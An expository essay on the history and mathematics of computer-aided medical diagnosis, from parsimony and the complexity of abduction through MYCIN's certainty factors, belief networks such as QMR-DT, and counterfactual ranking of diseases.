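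Real infections are not independent, however. Crowded rooms and poor hand hygiene spread both flu and COVID, so someone with one is more likely to have the other. Redelmeier and Shafir report that early pandemic guidelines prioritized patients without flu for COVID testing, and that later studies found similar rates of COVID in patients with and without other infections. A rule based on parsimony therefore withheld tests from people who needed them.

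Parsimony is easier to justify when two diseases exclude each other. One of Redelmeier and Shafir's examples is Addison's disease, in which the adrenal hormone cortisol is too low, and Cushing's syndrome, in which it is too high.

Later diagnostic programs have also had trouble with patients who have several diseases. *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?* describes a test of one program, Ada DX, on 93 cases of rare disease. The program's top suggestion at the time of diagnosis was wrong in ten cases, and seven of those patients had several diseases at once. For three of the seven, the program found some of the diseases but not all, and for the other four it was entirely wrong. *A Novel Diagnostic Decision Support System for Medical Professionals* reports that a prototype tested on hospital patients seemed to look for one main diagnosis, and names multiple diseases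 as one of the prototype's biggest difficulties.

### Why finding the best explanation is hard

Being able to score a set of diseases does not give a program a quick way to find the highest-scoring set. In *The computational complexity of abduction* (1991), Bylander, Josephson and colleagues proved that finding the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data is NP-hard in general. The paper later became a chapter of the book *Abductive Inference* (1994).

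Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. For 50 diseases, the cube is 125,000 steps. Checking every possible set of those diseases takes about 1.1 million billion steps, or 36 years at a million sets per second, and ten more diseases would make it about 36,000 years. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would provide an efficient method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

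Bylander and colleagues traced the difficulty of abduction to three main features, one of which is that some hypotheses are incompatible. If a patient cannot have both Addison's disease and Cushing's syndrome, choosing one to explain the first finding may leave another finding with no compatible cause, and the program has to go back and choose again. In a large problem, every choice may rule out others in this way.

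The effects of two conditions can also cancel out, as those of diarrhoea and vomiting on bicarbonate do. Adding a disease to a set can therefore stop the set from explaining a finding it explained before, so a program cannot determine what a set explains by considering each disease separately.

The remaining feature is that the program must find the best explanation, not just an adequate one. This is difficult even when no diseases conflict and no effects cancel, because the program must somehow rule out all the alternatives.

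Without these features, a simple procedure finds an irredundant cover quickly. It starts with every disease in the knowledge base and checks them from least to most common, removing each one if the remaining diseases still cover the findings. In Peng and Reggia's example, the program removes disease 1, because diseases 2, 3 and 4 still cover findings A and C. It keeps disease 2, the only remaining cause of A, and disease 3, the only remaining cause of C. It then removes disease 4. After four checks, it is left with diseases 2 and 3, the most probable of the 16 possible sets.

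The procedure avoids the rarest diseases whenever it can, but the set it chooses is not always the most probable. Suppose one disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 explains all the findings, and so does a pair of diseases that each affect 1 person in 900. The procedure removes the single disease first because it is slightly rarer, and ends up with the pair. If both sets fit the findings equally well, the single disease is about 800 times more likely than the pair.

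Bylander and colleagues identified a restricted class of abduction problems that a program can solve efficiently, but later work found that there are few others. *What Makes Propositional Abduction Tractable* examined knowledge bases written in logical formulas and concluded that efficient abduction essentially requires a language that cannot express both causal links and conflicts between hypotheses, although medicine needs to express both.

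The difficulty also depends on the question a program is given. *Abductive and Default Reasoning* proved that a program can generate some explanations quickly, but that deciding whether any explanation includes a particular hypothesis is NP-hard. It may therefore be harder for a program to determine whether lupus could be part of an explanation than to find any explanation at all. The problem becomes harder still if the knowledge base may contain arbitrary logical formulas. *Complexity of faceted explanations in propositional abduction* (Schmidt et al., 2025) reviews these results.

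### Assembling explanations in the blood bank

Some practical problems come close to the easy case. John Josephson's group at Ohio State University built RED, a program that helped blood banks identify antibodies in a patient's blood. An antibody can destroy transfused red cells that carry the substance it recognises. The laboratory therefore mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose surface substances it knows, and looks for reactions. The patient may have more than one antibody, so the technologist has to find a combination that accounts for all the reactions.

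The table shows a small made-up example in which the patient's serum reacts with cells 1, 2 and 4 but not with cell 3.

| Antibody | Cells it would react with |
|---|---|
| Anti-E | 1 and 2 |
| Anti-K | 2 and 4 |
| Anti-Fya | 4 |
| Anti-c | 1, 2 and 3 |

Anti-c is unlikely because cell 3 did not react. No single antibody accounts for the reactions of all three cells, but anti-E combined with either anti-K or anti-Fya does. Anti-E is in both explanations, so the technologist can be fairly confident of it, and can distinguish between anti-K and anti-Fya by testing a cell that would react with only one of them.

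*Computational Complexity of Hypothesis Assembly* (Allemang, Tanner and colleagues, 1987) used RED to study what makes this kind of problem manageable. If one antibody accounts for one reaction and a second antibody accounts for another, having both antibodies accounts for both reactions. The researchers call this the independence assumption, and it rules out the cancelling effects that make bicarbonate so awkward. (It differs from Peng and Reggia's assumption that diseases occur independently, which is about how often patients have both.)

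*Abduction by classification and assembly* (1986) describes a later version, RED-2, in which one part of the program assembled a composite explanation and another, the "overview critic", used the assembler to investigate alternatives. This check can establish whether a particular antibody is indispensable, as anti-E is in the example.

Diagnosis is harder in internal medicine than in the blood bank, but NP-hardness does not make every case there hard. The proof concerns the worst cases of a general problem and does not show how often such cases occur among patients. Bylander and colleagues note that exponential time may be fast enough for a small problem, while even time proportional to the square of the size may be too slow for a very large one. Their further claim that NP-hard problems "will not scale up to larger, more complex domains" is too strong, because programs now routinely solve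 large practical examples of other NP-hard problems, such as scheduling and checking the design of computer chips, by exploiting regularities in them.

Patients' findings supply such regularities. Every explanation must include a cause of each finding, so a program can start with the finding that has the fewest causes. Suppose that finding has 10 causes. For each one, the program picks a second finding that is still unexplained, with perhaps 20 causes, and then a third, with perhaps 50. It examines at most 10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000 combinations to find every set of up to three diseases that explains the findings, except sets with a redundant disease. There are more than 20 million sets of up to three among 500 diseases. This method helps less if the patient has only vague findings, such as fatigue and fever, or has many diseases at once.

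Szolovits and Pauker describe another shortcut, developed by Wu, which sorts the findings into groups that must each have a common cause and then looks for each group's cause. They report that it dramatically improved the search.

Proofs of hardness concern the task itself, so they apply to physicians as well as programs. If the exact problem is intractable, a physician who finds a good explanation in a few minutes either had an easy case or accepted the explanation without establishing that it was the best.

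## Can the candidates be ranked by probability?

The search through sets of diseases disappears if a program assumes that every patient has exactly one disease from its list. It can then apply Bayes' rule to each disease in turn. A second assumption shortens the arithmetic: among patients with the same disease, the findings are independent, so a fever makes dark urine neither more nor less likely. The program multiplies the prior probability of each disease by the probability of each finding in that disease, then divides by the total for all the diseases:

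P(D | F₁, F₂, …) = P(D) × P(F₁ | D) × P(F₂ | D) × … / (the same product, added up over every disease)

The program that de Dombal's group built at Leeds for acute abdominal pain ranked diseases by probability, assuming that findings are independent of one another within each disease. This assumption greatly reduces the number of estimates needed. With 10 diseases and 20 yes-or-no findings, a program needs only the probability of each finding in each disease, which is 200 numbers. Without the assumption, it needs the probability of every combination of findings in each disease, which is more than 10 million numbers.

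Both assumptions are often false. Suppose a patient has one of two equally common diseases, and a raised level of processed bilirubin in the blood occurs in 60% of cases of the first and 20% of cases of the second. A positive blood test raises the probability of the first disease from 50% to 75%. A urine test for the same pigment is positive in the same percentages of cases. A positive result on it adds almost no information, but a program that treats it as independent evidence raises the probability to 90%. INTERNIST-1, which scored diseases with points, made the same mistake.

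A program can drop the assumption of a single disease by calculating a separate yes-or-no answer for each one. MEDAS, an emergency-room program that covered 50 disorders, did this using a stored prior probability for each disorder and the probability of each symptom with and without it. Finin and Morris illustrate the method with a car that uses too much fuel and stalls when cold. A bad choke has a prior probability of 0.1. The probability of high fuel use is 0.5 with a bad choke and 0.25 without one, and the probability of stalling is 0.75 with a bad choke and 0.1 without one. Of 10,000 cars, 1,000 have a bad choke, and 375 of those show both symptoms. Of the other 9,000 cars, 225 show both. A car with both symptoms therefore has a bad choke with probability 375/600, or 0.625.

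When several symptoms usually occurred together, the program counted only the first one the physician reported. This was a crude way to avoid double counting, but it needed no extra probabilities.

A full model would not need these remedies, because it would hold the joint probability of every possible combination of diseases and findings. But the number of combinations doubles with each added disease or finding. The 1986 version of INTERNIST-1's knowledge base had 534 diseases and 4,040 findings, so the number of combinations has 1,377 digits. Szolovits and Pauker recall arguing in 1978 that even a small diagnostic problem would need vast numbers of joint probabilities, and that assuming independence everywhere was clearly wrong. Many designers in the 1970s therefore invented their own ways of scoring evidence.

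### Certainty factors

MYCIN stored its knowledge as rules of the form "if this evidence, then this hypothesis". In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, MYCIN's designers recall that the physicians who supplied the rules kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The designers first planned to attach probabilities to the rules. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan then developed the certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much the evidence raises (if positive) or lowers (if negative) belief in the hypothesis.

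When two rules bear on the same hypothesis, with certainty factors x and y, the program combines them as follows:

| Signs of x and y | Combined certainty factor |
|---|---|
| Both positive | x + y − xy |
| Both negative | x + y + xy |
| One of each | (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of the two, ignoring signs) |

Suppose one rule supports a bacterium with 0.5 and another with 0.9. Their combined support is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. If a third rule counts against the bacterium with −0.5, the result is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

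When rules form a chain, the program multiplies their certainty factors. In an example from Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model*, chest pain and shortness of breath together suggest a heart attack with a certainty factor of 0.9. A patient's grimace suggests chest pain with 0.7, and clutching the throat suggests shortness of breath with 0.9. The program takes the smaller of the two symptom values, 0.7, and multiplies it by the heart attack rule's 0.9 to get 0.63 for a heart attack.

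MYCIN's designers had to change the formula for weighing evidence for and against a conclusion in about 1977. The original version combined the evidence on each side separately and subtracted the total against from the total in favour. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring the total in favour to 0.999, and one contrary rule of 0.8 would then leave 0.199. The program ignored anything below 0.2, so one contrary rule could cancel all the favourable ones. The revised formula gives 0.995 for the same evidence.

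MYCIN's developers knew of other oddities and left them in place. Suppose a rule gives a disease a certainty factor of 0.4 if a patient has A, B or C. A patient with all three should still get 0.4, but MYCIN required the rule's author to split it into three rules, which combine to give 0.78. Many weak rules could likewise add up to near-certainty, even if the expert who wrote them did not intend it.

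### Probability in disguise

MYCIN's designers defined a positive certainty factor as, in effect, the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, pointed out that this can put the candidates in the wrong order. Suppose some evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%. The first loses 10 of its 20 points of doubt, so its certainty factor is 0.5. The second loses 60 of its 80 points, so its certainty factor is 0.75. The program ranks the second higher, although the first is more probable. The designers answered that the two measures nearly agree when prior probabilities are small, which is a reasonable assumption when identifying a bacterium among many candidates. But they also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must start at 50% or more.

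Adams also found that the formula, under this definition, assumes findings to be independent in the whole population as well as among patients with the disease. This assumption limits the certainty factors an expert can consistently assign, though someone writing rules one at a time would be unlikely to notice. If 1 patient in 11 has a disease, a finding with a certainty factor of 0.7 raises its probability to 8 in 11. A second independent finding can multiply that probability by at most 11/8, since the result cannot exceed 1, so its certainty factor can be at most about 0.04.

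Heckerman's earlier paper, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), showed that the original definition was inconsistent with the combining formula and proposed a new one based on the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For evidence in favour, the certainty factor becomes 1 minus 1 divided by the ratio, so two pieces of evidence with ratios of 2 and 10 have certainty factors of 0.5 and 0.9. Bayes' rule combines them by multiplying the ratios to get 20, which gives a certainty factor of 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. MYCIN's formula gives the same result when it combines 0.5 and 0.9.

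The formula was therefore part of probability theory, and it assumed that findings were independent. Heckerman argues that this assumption is stricter than the one in the simplest Bayesian program, because the findings must also be independent among all the patients who do not have the disease. Among people without hepatitis, for example, some have pneumonia, which causes both fever and cough, and others have a broken leg, which causes neither. Fever and cough therefore tend to occur together in this group, even if they are independent within each disease.

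### When one cause lowers another

Certainty factors fail most clearly when a finding has two possible causes. In Heckerman's example, a burglar alarm suggests a burglary with a certainty factor of 0.99, but an earthquake can also set off the alarm, with a factor of 0.95. If the radio reports an earthquake, multiplying the factors along the chain from newscast to earthquake to alarm to burglary gives the burglary a certainty factor of 0.94, even though the news should make a burglary less likely. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries does not help, because the rule would also apply when the alarm has not sounded.

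A probabilistic network, also called a belief network or Bayesian network, avoids this. It is a graph in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows usually run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' states. Leaving out an arrow assumes independence, which reduces the number of probabilities needed. The alarm story has six yes-or-no items: the burglary, the earthquake, the alarm, the newscast and telephone calls from two neighbours. A full joint model of them needs 63 probabilities, and a network needs 12.

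Gregory Cooper and Judea Pearl analysed such networks in the early 1980s. According to Szolovits and Pauker, the critical insight was that even in a large network most items have no direct relation to most others. (Geneticists had published equivalent techniques in 1975, for pedigrees with inbreeding, but computer scientists did not hear of them until much later.)

For diagnosis, take two diseases that occur independently. A affects 1% of people and B affects 5%. Each causes a certain finding with a causal strength of 0.8, and nothing else causes it. In a population of 100,000:

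| Diseases present | People | People with the finding |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 950 | 760 |
| B only | 4,950 | 3,960 |
| Both | 50 | 48 |
| Neither | 94,050 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **4,768** |

Of the 4,768 people with the finding, 808 have disease A, so the finding raises the probability of A from 1% to 17%. If a test then confirms B, only the 4,008 people with both B and the finding remain, and 48 of them (1.2%) have A. As with flu and COVID, confirming B reverses nearly all of the increase, an effect often called explaining away. It happens only because the patient is known to have the finding. In someone who has not been examined for it, confirming B leaves the probability of A at 1%.

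How far A's probability falls depends on how strongly B causes the finding. If B's causal strength were only 0.1, the finding would raise A's probability to 62%, and confirming B would lower it to 8%, still eight times the prior. When INTERNIST-1 concluded that a disease was present, it removed the findings on that disease's profile, however weakly the disease caused them. This is nearly right for a strong cause but badly wrong for a weak one.

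MEDAS could not make the correction either, because it calculated each disorder's probability separately. In Finin and Morris's car example, the entry for a bad choke lists a bad carburettor chip as if it were a symptom, since the two faults often occur together. Confirming the bad chip would raise the probability of a bad choke from 0.625 to about 0.77, even though the chip alone could explain the fuel use and the stalling.

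### QMR-DT

Shwe, Middleton and colleagues at Stanford University, working with Cooper at Pittsburgh, tried to do for all of internal medicine what the table does for two diseases. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (1991) describes their system, QMR-DT (DT stands for "decision theoretic"). They converted the 1986 INTERNIST-1 knowledge base into a two-layer network, with 534 diseases above and 4,040 findings below, joined by 40,740 arrows.

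A finding in this network has about ten possible causes on average, and a complete probability table for ten causes has 1,024 entries. Shwe and colleagues instead assumed that each disease causes the finding independently. This assumption gives the causal-strength formula that Peng and Reggia used, which needs only ten numbers.

They threw away the evoking strengths, since Bayes' rule can work out how strongly a finding points to a disease from the priors and the causal strengths. For the causal strengths they asked Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's developers, what range of probabilities he had in mind for each value of frequency, and took the midpoints. They also found a use for import:

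| Value | Causal strength, from frequency | Probability that a major disease caused the finding, from import |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.92 |

The right-hand column supplied the leak probability, which is the chance that a finding appears when no listed disease has caused it, whether because of an unlisted disease, a false-positive test or no particular cause. Without it, if a patient had one finding that no listed disease explains, the patient's findings would have a probability of zero under every hypothesis, as in Peng and Reggia's formula. Suppose that the listed diseases produce a finding in 2% of patients. If its import is 1, the listed diseases account for 39% of its appearances, and the leak probability is 0.02 × 0.61/0.39, or about 3%. If its import is 5, the leak probability is 0.02 × 0.08/0.92,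 or about 0.2%.

The largest leak was 0.153, for a fast heartbeat. One of the smallest, about 6 in 100 million, was for growing the tularaemia bacterium from a patient's blood, which hardly ever happens without the disease.

The prior probabilities came from the records of about 192,000 patients who left American hospitals in 1984, adjusted for age and sex. They ranged from 0.02 for asthma, angina and diabetes to 0.00002 for a rare hormonal disorder. Only about 60% of the disease names closely matched the hospital codes. For the others, the researchers added codes together, treated a broader code as an upper limit, or used clinical experience to correct obvious outliers. In one test case, the program gave a man's correct diagnosis, primary aldosteronism, a probability of zero because the hospital statistics listed 3,000 patients with the condition, all of them women. Bayes' rule multiplies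 by the prior, so no finding could have raised the probability above zero. The researchers therefore changed the number of men with the condition to 1,000.

Shwe and colleagues list several ways the model is wrong. It treats diseases as independent, though a narrowed aortic valve makes heart failure much more likely. It has no intermediate states such as high blood calcium, so in a patient with an overactive parathyroid gland, constipation does not raise the probability of muscle weakness, though high calcium can cause both. It does not represent degrees of severity. It also inherits INTERNIST-1's confusion of causes with effects, so it treats smoking as an effect of a heart attack. The researchers chose to start with these simplifications and fix the ones that proved to matter.

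### The cost of an exact answer

Applying Bayes' rule directly to 534 diseases means adding up probabilities for every possible combination of them. Shwe and colleagues calculated that this would take more than 10¹⁴⁴ years on a machine performing 100 billion multiplications a second.

A much better method relies on a difference between absent and present findings. As in Peng and Reggia's formula, the probability that a finding is absent is a product with one factor for each disease (and here one for the leak), so the program can deal with the diseases one at a time. The probability that the finding is present is 1 minus that product, and this difference doesn't separate into one factor per disease. Once the finding is present, the probability of each cause therefore depends on the others, as it did with A and B.

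The program can get around this by rewriting the findings that are present in terms of absences. For two findings,

P(both present) = 1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent)

Each term on the right is a product that is easy to compute, but the number of terms doubles with each present finding, from eight for three findings to sixteen for four. Absent findings add very little work. Heckerman's Quickscore algorithm uses this structure. According to Shwe and colleagues, it took about a minute to solve a case with about nine findings on a Macintosh of the time. At that rate, a case with 18 present findings would take over eight hours, and one with 31 would take about eight years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more findings in the same time.

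QMR-DT therefore estimated the probabilities by random sampling. In the basic method, the program draws a random set of diseases, including each disease with its prior probability, and calculates how probable the patient's findings would be given that set. This probability is the sample's weight. After many samples, the program estimates the probability of a disease by dividing the weight of the samples that contain it by the total weight.

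Most of these samples are useless. In the example with A and B, 94% of the invented patients have neither disease and get a weight of zero. A disease with a prior of 0.00002 would turn up less than once, on average, in 40,000 samples. The program instead drew likely diseases more often than their priors warranted and reduced the weights to compensate. It took its first guess at the likely diseases from a procedure much like INTERNIST-1's and revised the guess as samples came in. A poor guess slows the method down but does not change the answer it approaches.

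Sampling for a finite time does not guarantee accurate probabilities. Middleton, Shwe and colleagues tested the program in the second part of the same work. They had no exact answers to compare with on most cases, so they ran the sampling twice and checked whether the results agreed. The results usually agreed on teaching cases but often disagreed on conference cases, which have more findings and often several diseases. A modified sampling method did better.

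In 1999, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan proposed another approach, a variational method. It replaces the awkward expression for a present finding with a simple product that is never smaller than the true value. With diseases A and B, the probability of the finding is 0 with neither disease, 0.8 with one and 0.96 with both. One possible replacement starts at 0.535 and multiplies by 1.495 for each disease present, giving 0.535, 0.8 and 1.196, which is exact for one disease and too high for neither or both.

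Because the replacement has one factor per disease, the program can again treat the diseases separately. It adjusts the two numbers for each finding to make the overall estimate as low as possible, since the estimate can never fall below the true value. It can also treat a few findings exactly and replace only the rest, though each exact finding still doubles the computation. A replaced finding no longer links its causes directly, so the program loses some of the effect by which one cause makes another less probable.

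### How far the ranking depends on the numbers

MYCIN's certainty factors came mostly from the judgement of a few physicians, who considered more than probability. The designers explain that a rule might give extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in a burned patient because the infection is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints a 1976 exchange of messages in which Jan Aikins, a member of the project, worried that specialists on the East Coast would not accept Stanford's numbers.

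MYCIN's exact certainty factors mattered less than the argument implies. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every certainty factor to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1 allowed, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. Rounding had limited effect because MYCIN's chains of rules were short, a single rule often settled a conclusion, and one drug can cover many organisms. Rounding would have mattered more in a program that had to name the single best diagnosis.

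QMR-DT had to do that. Middleton and colleagues tested it on 23 cases from a continuing education service for physicians, each with one disease and an average of 18 findings present and 20 absent. They compared it with QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1, with a version of Bayes' rule that assumes a single disease, and with two altered versions of QMR-DT:

| Program | Correct disease first | In top 5 | In top 20 |
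|---|---|---|---|
| QMR | 11 | 21 | 22 |
| Bayes' rule, single disease | 13 | 20 | 23 |
| QMR-DT | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| QMR-DT, every disease equally common | 10 | 18 | 21 |
| QMR-DT, same leak for every finding | 12 | 14 | 16 |

The difference between QMR and QMR-DT was not statistically significant, though 23 cases were too few to detect a modest one. QMR also had a newer knowledge base and a richer vocabulary. The single-disease program had an advantage because every test case had only one disease. Testing QMR-DT's main attraction, its ability to handle several diseases at once, would have required multiple-disease cases, which the researchers left for later. QMR-DT was also slow, averaging 94 minutes per case against 5 to 20 seconds for QMR.

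Giving every disease the same prior probability hardly changed the ranking. Middleton and colleagues suggest that their priors may have been inaccurate, or that the findings outweighed them. The second explanation is plausible. The most common disease in the model was 1,000 times as common as the rarest, but a single finding with a causal strength of 0.8 and a leak probability of 0.001 favours a disease that causes it over one that doesn't by a factor of about 800, and these patients had many findings. When there are few findings, the priors matter a great deal. With only one finding, disease A has a probability of 17%, but it would have 52% if it were as common as B.

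Giving every finding the same leak probability was the only change to the model that made the ranking significantly worse. Giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, fell from first place to 352nd, and a spasm of the oesophagus fell from fourth to 445th. The uniform value was 1 in 100,000, far below the average leak of about 1 in 550. With its proper leak of 0.153, a fast heartbeat raises the odds of a disease that causes it half the time by a factor of about 4, relative to a disease that never causes it. With a leak of 1 in 100,000, the factor is 50,000, so even a fast heartbeat caused by nerves seems to need a disease to explain it. Middleton and colleagues acknowledge that a higher uniform value might have done less damage.

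The leak probabilities were also among the least certain numbers in the model. They were based on one researcher's assessments of 44 findings, and import explained only 41% of the variation in his assessments.

Middleton and colleagues compared only how QMR and QMR-DT ranked the diseases, because QMR's scores are not probabilities. Their results therefore don't show whether a disease that QMR-DT gave a 70% probability was present about 70% of the time. A physician deciding whether to start a risky treatment would need to know that, and this need was a large part of the reason for replacing QMR's scores.

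## Is the most probable disease the best explanation?

The Leeds program and QMR-DT ranked diseases by posterior probability. Their designers in effect assumed that the most probable disease is the best explanation of a patient's findings, and that a separate measure of how well a disease explains those findings is therefore unnecessary.

Philosophers who defend inference to the best explanation usually want to give a hypothesis extra credit for explaining the evidence well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes van Fraassen's objection that a rule for giving this credit adds nothing if it agrees with Bayes' rule. If it doesn't agree, a person who follows it may accept a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Defenders answer that departing from Bayes' rule might still be worthwhile if it gave the true hypothesis a high probability sooner.

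A more modest position is that judgements about explanation can supply the numbers Bayes' rule needs when nobody has measured them. The early programs relied on such judgements, including INTERNIST-1's evoking strengths. The method has risks because people sometimes grossly overrate the probability of simple explanations, as the psychologist Tania Lombrozo found.

Choosing by probability alone also favours vague answers. "Some disease of the liver" is always at least as probable as "viral hepatitis", because everyone with viral hepatitis has a liver disease. This matters little when a program lists only diseases described in similar detail. A more serious problem is that a patient may have a disease that did not cause the finding.

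### Present, but not the cause

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) separates the question of whether a woman who developed diabetes took the drug Lipitor from the question of whether Lipitor caused her diabetes. Bayes' rule can estimate the probability that she took the drug. But even when we know she took it, we can remain uncertain whether it caused her diabetes, and we can't use a posterior probability to answer that kind of question.

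Suppose half of a group of patients have disease H, which has a causal strength of 0.05 for a finding. Disease R affects only 5% of them but has a causal strength of 0.9 for the same finding. Unlisted causes produce the finding in 2% of patients, and the causes act independently. Of 100,000 such patients, 8,750 have the finding.

| Of the 8,750 patients with the finding | Disease H | Disease R |
|---|---|---|
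| Have the disease | 5,545 (63%) | 4,522 (52%) |
| Have the finding at least partly because of the disease | 2,500 (29%) | 4,500 (51%) |
| Would lose the finding if a doctor cured the disease | 2,340 (27%) | 4,300 (49%) |

H is more probable than R mainly because it was more common to begin with. The finding raises H's probability only from 50% to 63%, but raises R's from 5% to 52%. R produces the finding in 4,500 patients, but in 200 of them H or an unlisted cause also produces it. Curing R would not remove the finding in those 200, so the last row is smaller than the one above it.

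Comparing whole sets of diseases, as Peng and Reggia did, does not change the order. H alone is the most probable set, at 37%. R alone and both diseases together each have a probability of 26%, and 11% of the patients have neither.

If every patient has exactly one disease and that disease produces all the findings, there is no difference between a disease being present and being the cause. The Leeds program assumed a single disease, and some new systems still come close to this. *ProbMedTOD* (2026) describes a program that questions patients about their history and calculates each disease's posterior probability on the assumption that one disease is mainly responsible. That assumption is reasonable for an otherwise healthy student with a sore throat, but much less so for patients with several chronic illnesses, like most of those in the Swiss hospital study.

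### Ranking diseases by what a cure would remove

In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020), Richens, Lee and Johri of Babylon Health, a London company that offered automated diagnosis and triage, proposed ranking diseases by a calculation like the one in the table's last row. One example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Many such patients have emphysema, a lung disease, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. Angina, pain from a poor blood supply to the heart, is a better diagnosis.

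Their main measure, expected disablement, is the number of the patient's findings that curing the disease would be expected to remove. With one finding, it is the probability that the cure would remove it, so R scores 0.49 and H scores 0.27. With several findings, the program adds the probabilities. A disease whose cure would remove each of three findings with a probability of 0.5 scores 1.5, so it ranks above a disease whose cure would certainly remove one finding but no others. A second measure, expected sufficiency, is the number of findings expected to remain if a doctor removed every other cause.

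The question is counterfactual, meaning that it asks what would have happened if something had been different. An ordinary posterior cannot answer it, because the answer involves the finding both as present, which it is, and as absent, which it might have been. The standard calculation has three steps:

1. Use the findings to update the probabilities of everything hidden, including which disease produced which finding.
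2. Remove the disease and leave everything else as it was.
3. Work out which findings would remain.

The first step, which the field calls abduction, is too slow in a large network. Richens and colleagues instead joined two copies of the patient model, one with the disease and one without, that share the same hidden causes. The resulting formula is much like the one for the posterior and, like Quickscore, becomes slow to compute when many findings are present.

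### The test against doctors

For the test, doctors wrote 1,671 short cases, each describing a typical patient with one disease. A program ranked all the diseases in a network of hundreds, first by posterior probability and then by the counterfactual measures. The network and its numbers stayed the same, so any difference came from the ranking method. The two counterfactual measures gave almost identical results, and the figures here are for expected sufficiency.

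The counterfactual ranking placed the correct disease higher in 24.7% of cases and lower in 1.9%. Its advantage in choosing the top disease was small, with an accuracy 2.5% higher. When the program could list more than five diseases, the counterfactual ranking missed the correct one about 30% less often. It helped most with rare diseases:

| How common the disease is | Cases | Average position by probability | Average position by counterfactual ranking | Cases where the counterfactual ranking placed it higher |
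|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 131 | 2.85 | 2.50 | 15% |
| Common | 413 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 19% |
| Uncommon | 546 | 3.72 | 3.01 | 25% |
| Rare | 353 | 4.35 | 3.72 | 29% |
| Very rare | 210 | 5.45 | 4.38 | 33% |
| Extremely rare | 18 | 4.22 | 3.56 | 28% |

Richens and colleagues also gave each of 44 doctors at least 50 of the cases. The doctors listed as many diseases as they liked, 2.58 on average, and the program gave a list of the same length. The correct disease was on the doctors' lists 71.40% of the time. It was on the program's list 72.52% of the time when the program ranked diseases by probability and 77.26% when it ranked them counterfactually. The counterfactual program did better than 32 of the doctors and tied with one.

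The doctors could read free-text notes that the program did not receive, but they could not question or examine anyone. The researchers preferred written cases to hospital records because a recorded diagnosis may be wrong. But the writer of a case already knows the answer and chooses symptoms to suit it.

The scoring probably also favoured the counterfactual method. The correct answer was always the disease the writer had used to generate the symptoms. Ranking by probability places common diseases highly because the patient may well have them for other reasons, and here those counted as mistakes. This is a fair way to score a diagnosis, but it means the improvement came from using the network to answer a more suitable question, not from better medical knowledge.

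### What the calculation assumes

Data alone cannot show whether a patient would have had a symptom without the disease. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people with a disease get headaches, as do 12 of every 100 similar people without it. If the disease never prevents headaches, 12 of the 30 with headaches would have had one anyway, so for a patient with the disease and a headache, the probability that a cure would have prevented the headache is 60%. But if the disease causes headaches in some people and prevents them in others, all 30 might owe their headaches to it, while the 12 who would otherwise have had one are among the 70 without headaches. The same data therefore allow any probability from 60% to 100%. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to chains of several causes.

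Richens and colleagues obtained exact answers by assuming, like QMR-DT's designers, that each disease can produce a finding by itself and never prevents one. Opposing effects like those of diarrhoea and vomiting on bicarbonate violate this assumption. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, discusses a symptom that appears only when two diseases are both present. Expected sufficiency would give neither disease any credit, because neither is enough alone, while expected disablement would give both full credit, because curing either would remove the symptom. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) proposes probabilities for such joint causes.

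The network also had no links between diseases, so it could not represent cirrhosis causing portal hypertension. In a network with such links, ranking diseases by what a cure would remove creates another problem. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Probability of Root Cause*, prove that, under the usual assumptions, a cause can never score higher than a later cause through which all of its effect passes. If a patient vomits blood because cirrhosis led to portal hypertension and then to varices, the varices always score at least as high as the cirrhosis.

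Lu and colleagues propose a measure of how likely each factor is to be the root cause, meaning one that affects the outcome without merely passing on the effect of an earlier factor. They illustrate it with a small network of risk factors for high blood pressure. The patient has high blood pressure, and nothing else is known:

| Factor | Probability that it is present | Probability that removing it would remove the high blood pressure | Probability that it is the root cause |
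|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Unhealthy diet | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Chest pain | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Heartburn | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| No daily exercise | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the first column, chest pain and heartburn rank above lack of exercise although neither causes high blood pressure in this network, which confirms the objection to ranking by probability. The other two columns serve different practical purposes. A doctor may need to treat the heart disease now, whatever started it, and change the diet to stop the problem returning. Lu and colleagues worked through numerical examples and did not test their measure on patients.

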